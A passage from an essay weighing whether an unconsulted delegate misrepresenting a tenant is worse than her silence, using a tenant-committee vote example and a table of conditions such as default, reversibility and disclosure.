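A committee could partly address this by counting unconfirmed delegates separately. The minutes would then show a vote of 7 to 5 against the room among the tenants who came, and 23 to 5 against it among delegates that hadn't consulted anyone. Readers could see that 28 tenants were still unheard. The committee could also give those tenants two weeks to confirm or change their delegates' votes, and drop the votes of anyone who didn't reply. This would preserve the delegates' warnings about problems such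 as daytime noise without presenting guesses as the tenants' own votes. But the busiest tenants, who had the best reason to want a delegate, are also the least likely to reply in time.

### When each side is right

Whether a caricature is worse than silence depends mainly on four conditions.

| Condition | A poor stand-in may be better | Silence is probably better |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Silence counts as agreement with the other side | Silence leads someone to postpone the vote or contact her |
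| Reversibility | She can reopen the decision after she learns of it | The decision takes effect before she can object |
| Disclosure | Listeners know nobody consulted her and still count her as unheard | Listeners take the speech as hers and record that she took part |
| Whether she can still speak | She can contradict the stand-in, and people will believe her | She can't contradict it, though someone might find a way to reach her |

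Whether false representation is worse than silence probably depends most on how silence is treated. If the landlord counts every silent tenant as agreeing with him, even a badly exaggerated objection may be closer to what the tenants want than the agreement he would otherwise assume, as in the simple model of exaggeration. If the committee usually phones people before it votes, the same objection could replace a real answer with a false one.

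When a decision can't be undone, a stand-in's mistakes are more serious, but silence is also more harmful if the default is bad. Suppose the landlord plans to demolish the only room suitable for music, and will do so on Friday unless a tenant objects. Nadia would lose the room for good if nobody spoke for her, so a delegate that objected for an invented religious reason could still help her. If the landlord were instead about to build the room, the same objection could permanently deprive her of it.

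Disclosure works only if it changes what listeners do, and in Christopher Pelkey's case it didn't. A rule against counting an unconsulted tenant as heard would protect Nadia better than a label on her delegate, because the rule doesn't depend on how well people resist a convincing speech.

The argument from the empty seat hardly applies to someone like Mr T, who will never be able to say what he wants and so has no later chance to be heard that he could lose. It applies most strongly to people who can't object now but might be able to communicate if others kept trying, as facilitated communication showed. Nadia is better off than both, provided her neighbours believe her over her delegate.

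These conditions can conflict. The landlord may count silence as agreement and refuse to wait, while Nadia's delegate still knows only her age and religion. The delegate could avoid both caricature and silence by telling the landlord that nobody has asked Nadia, that he shouldn't count her as agreeing, and that he should wait until someone has spoken to her. It can make that request while assuming very little about her and nothing about her religion. If she turns out to agree with him, the delegate will have delayed them both by a few days.
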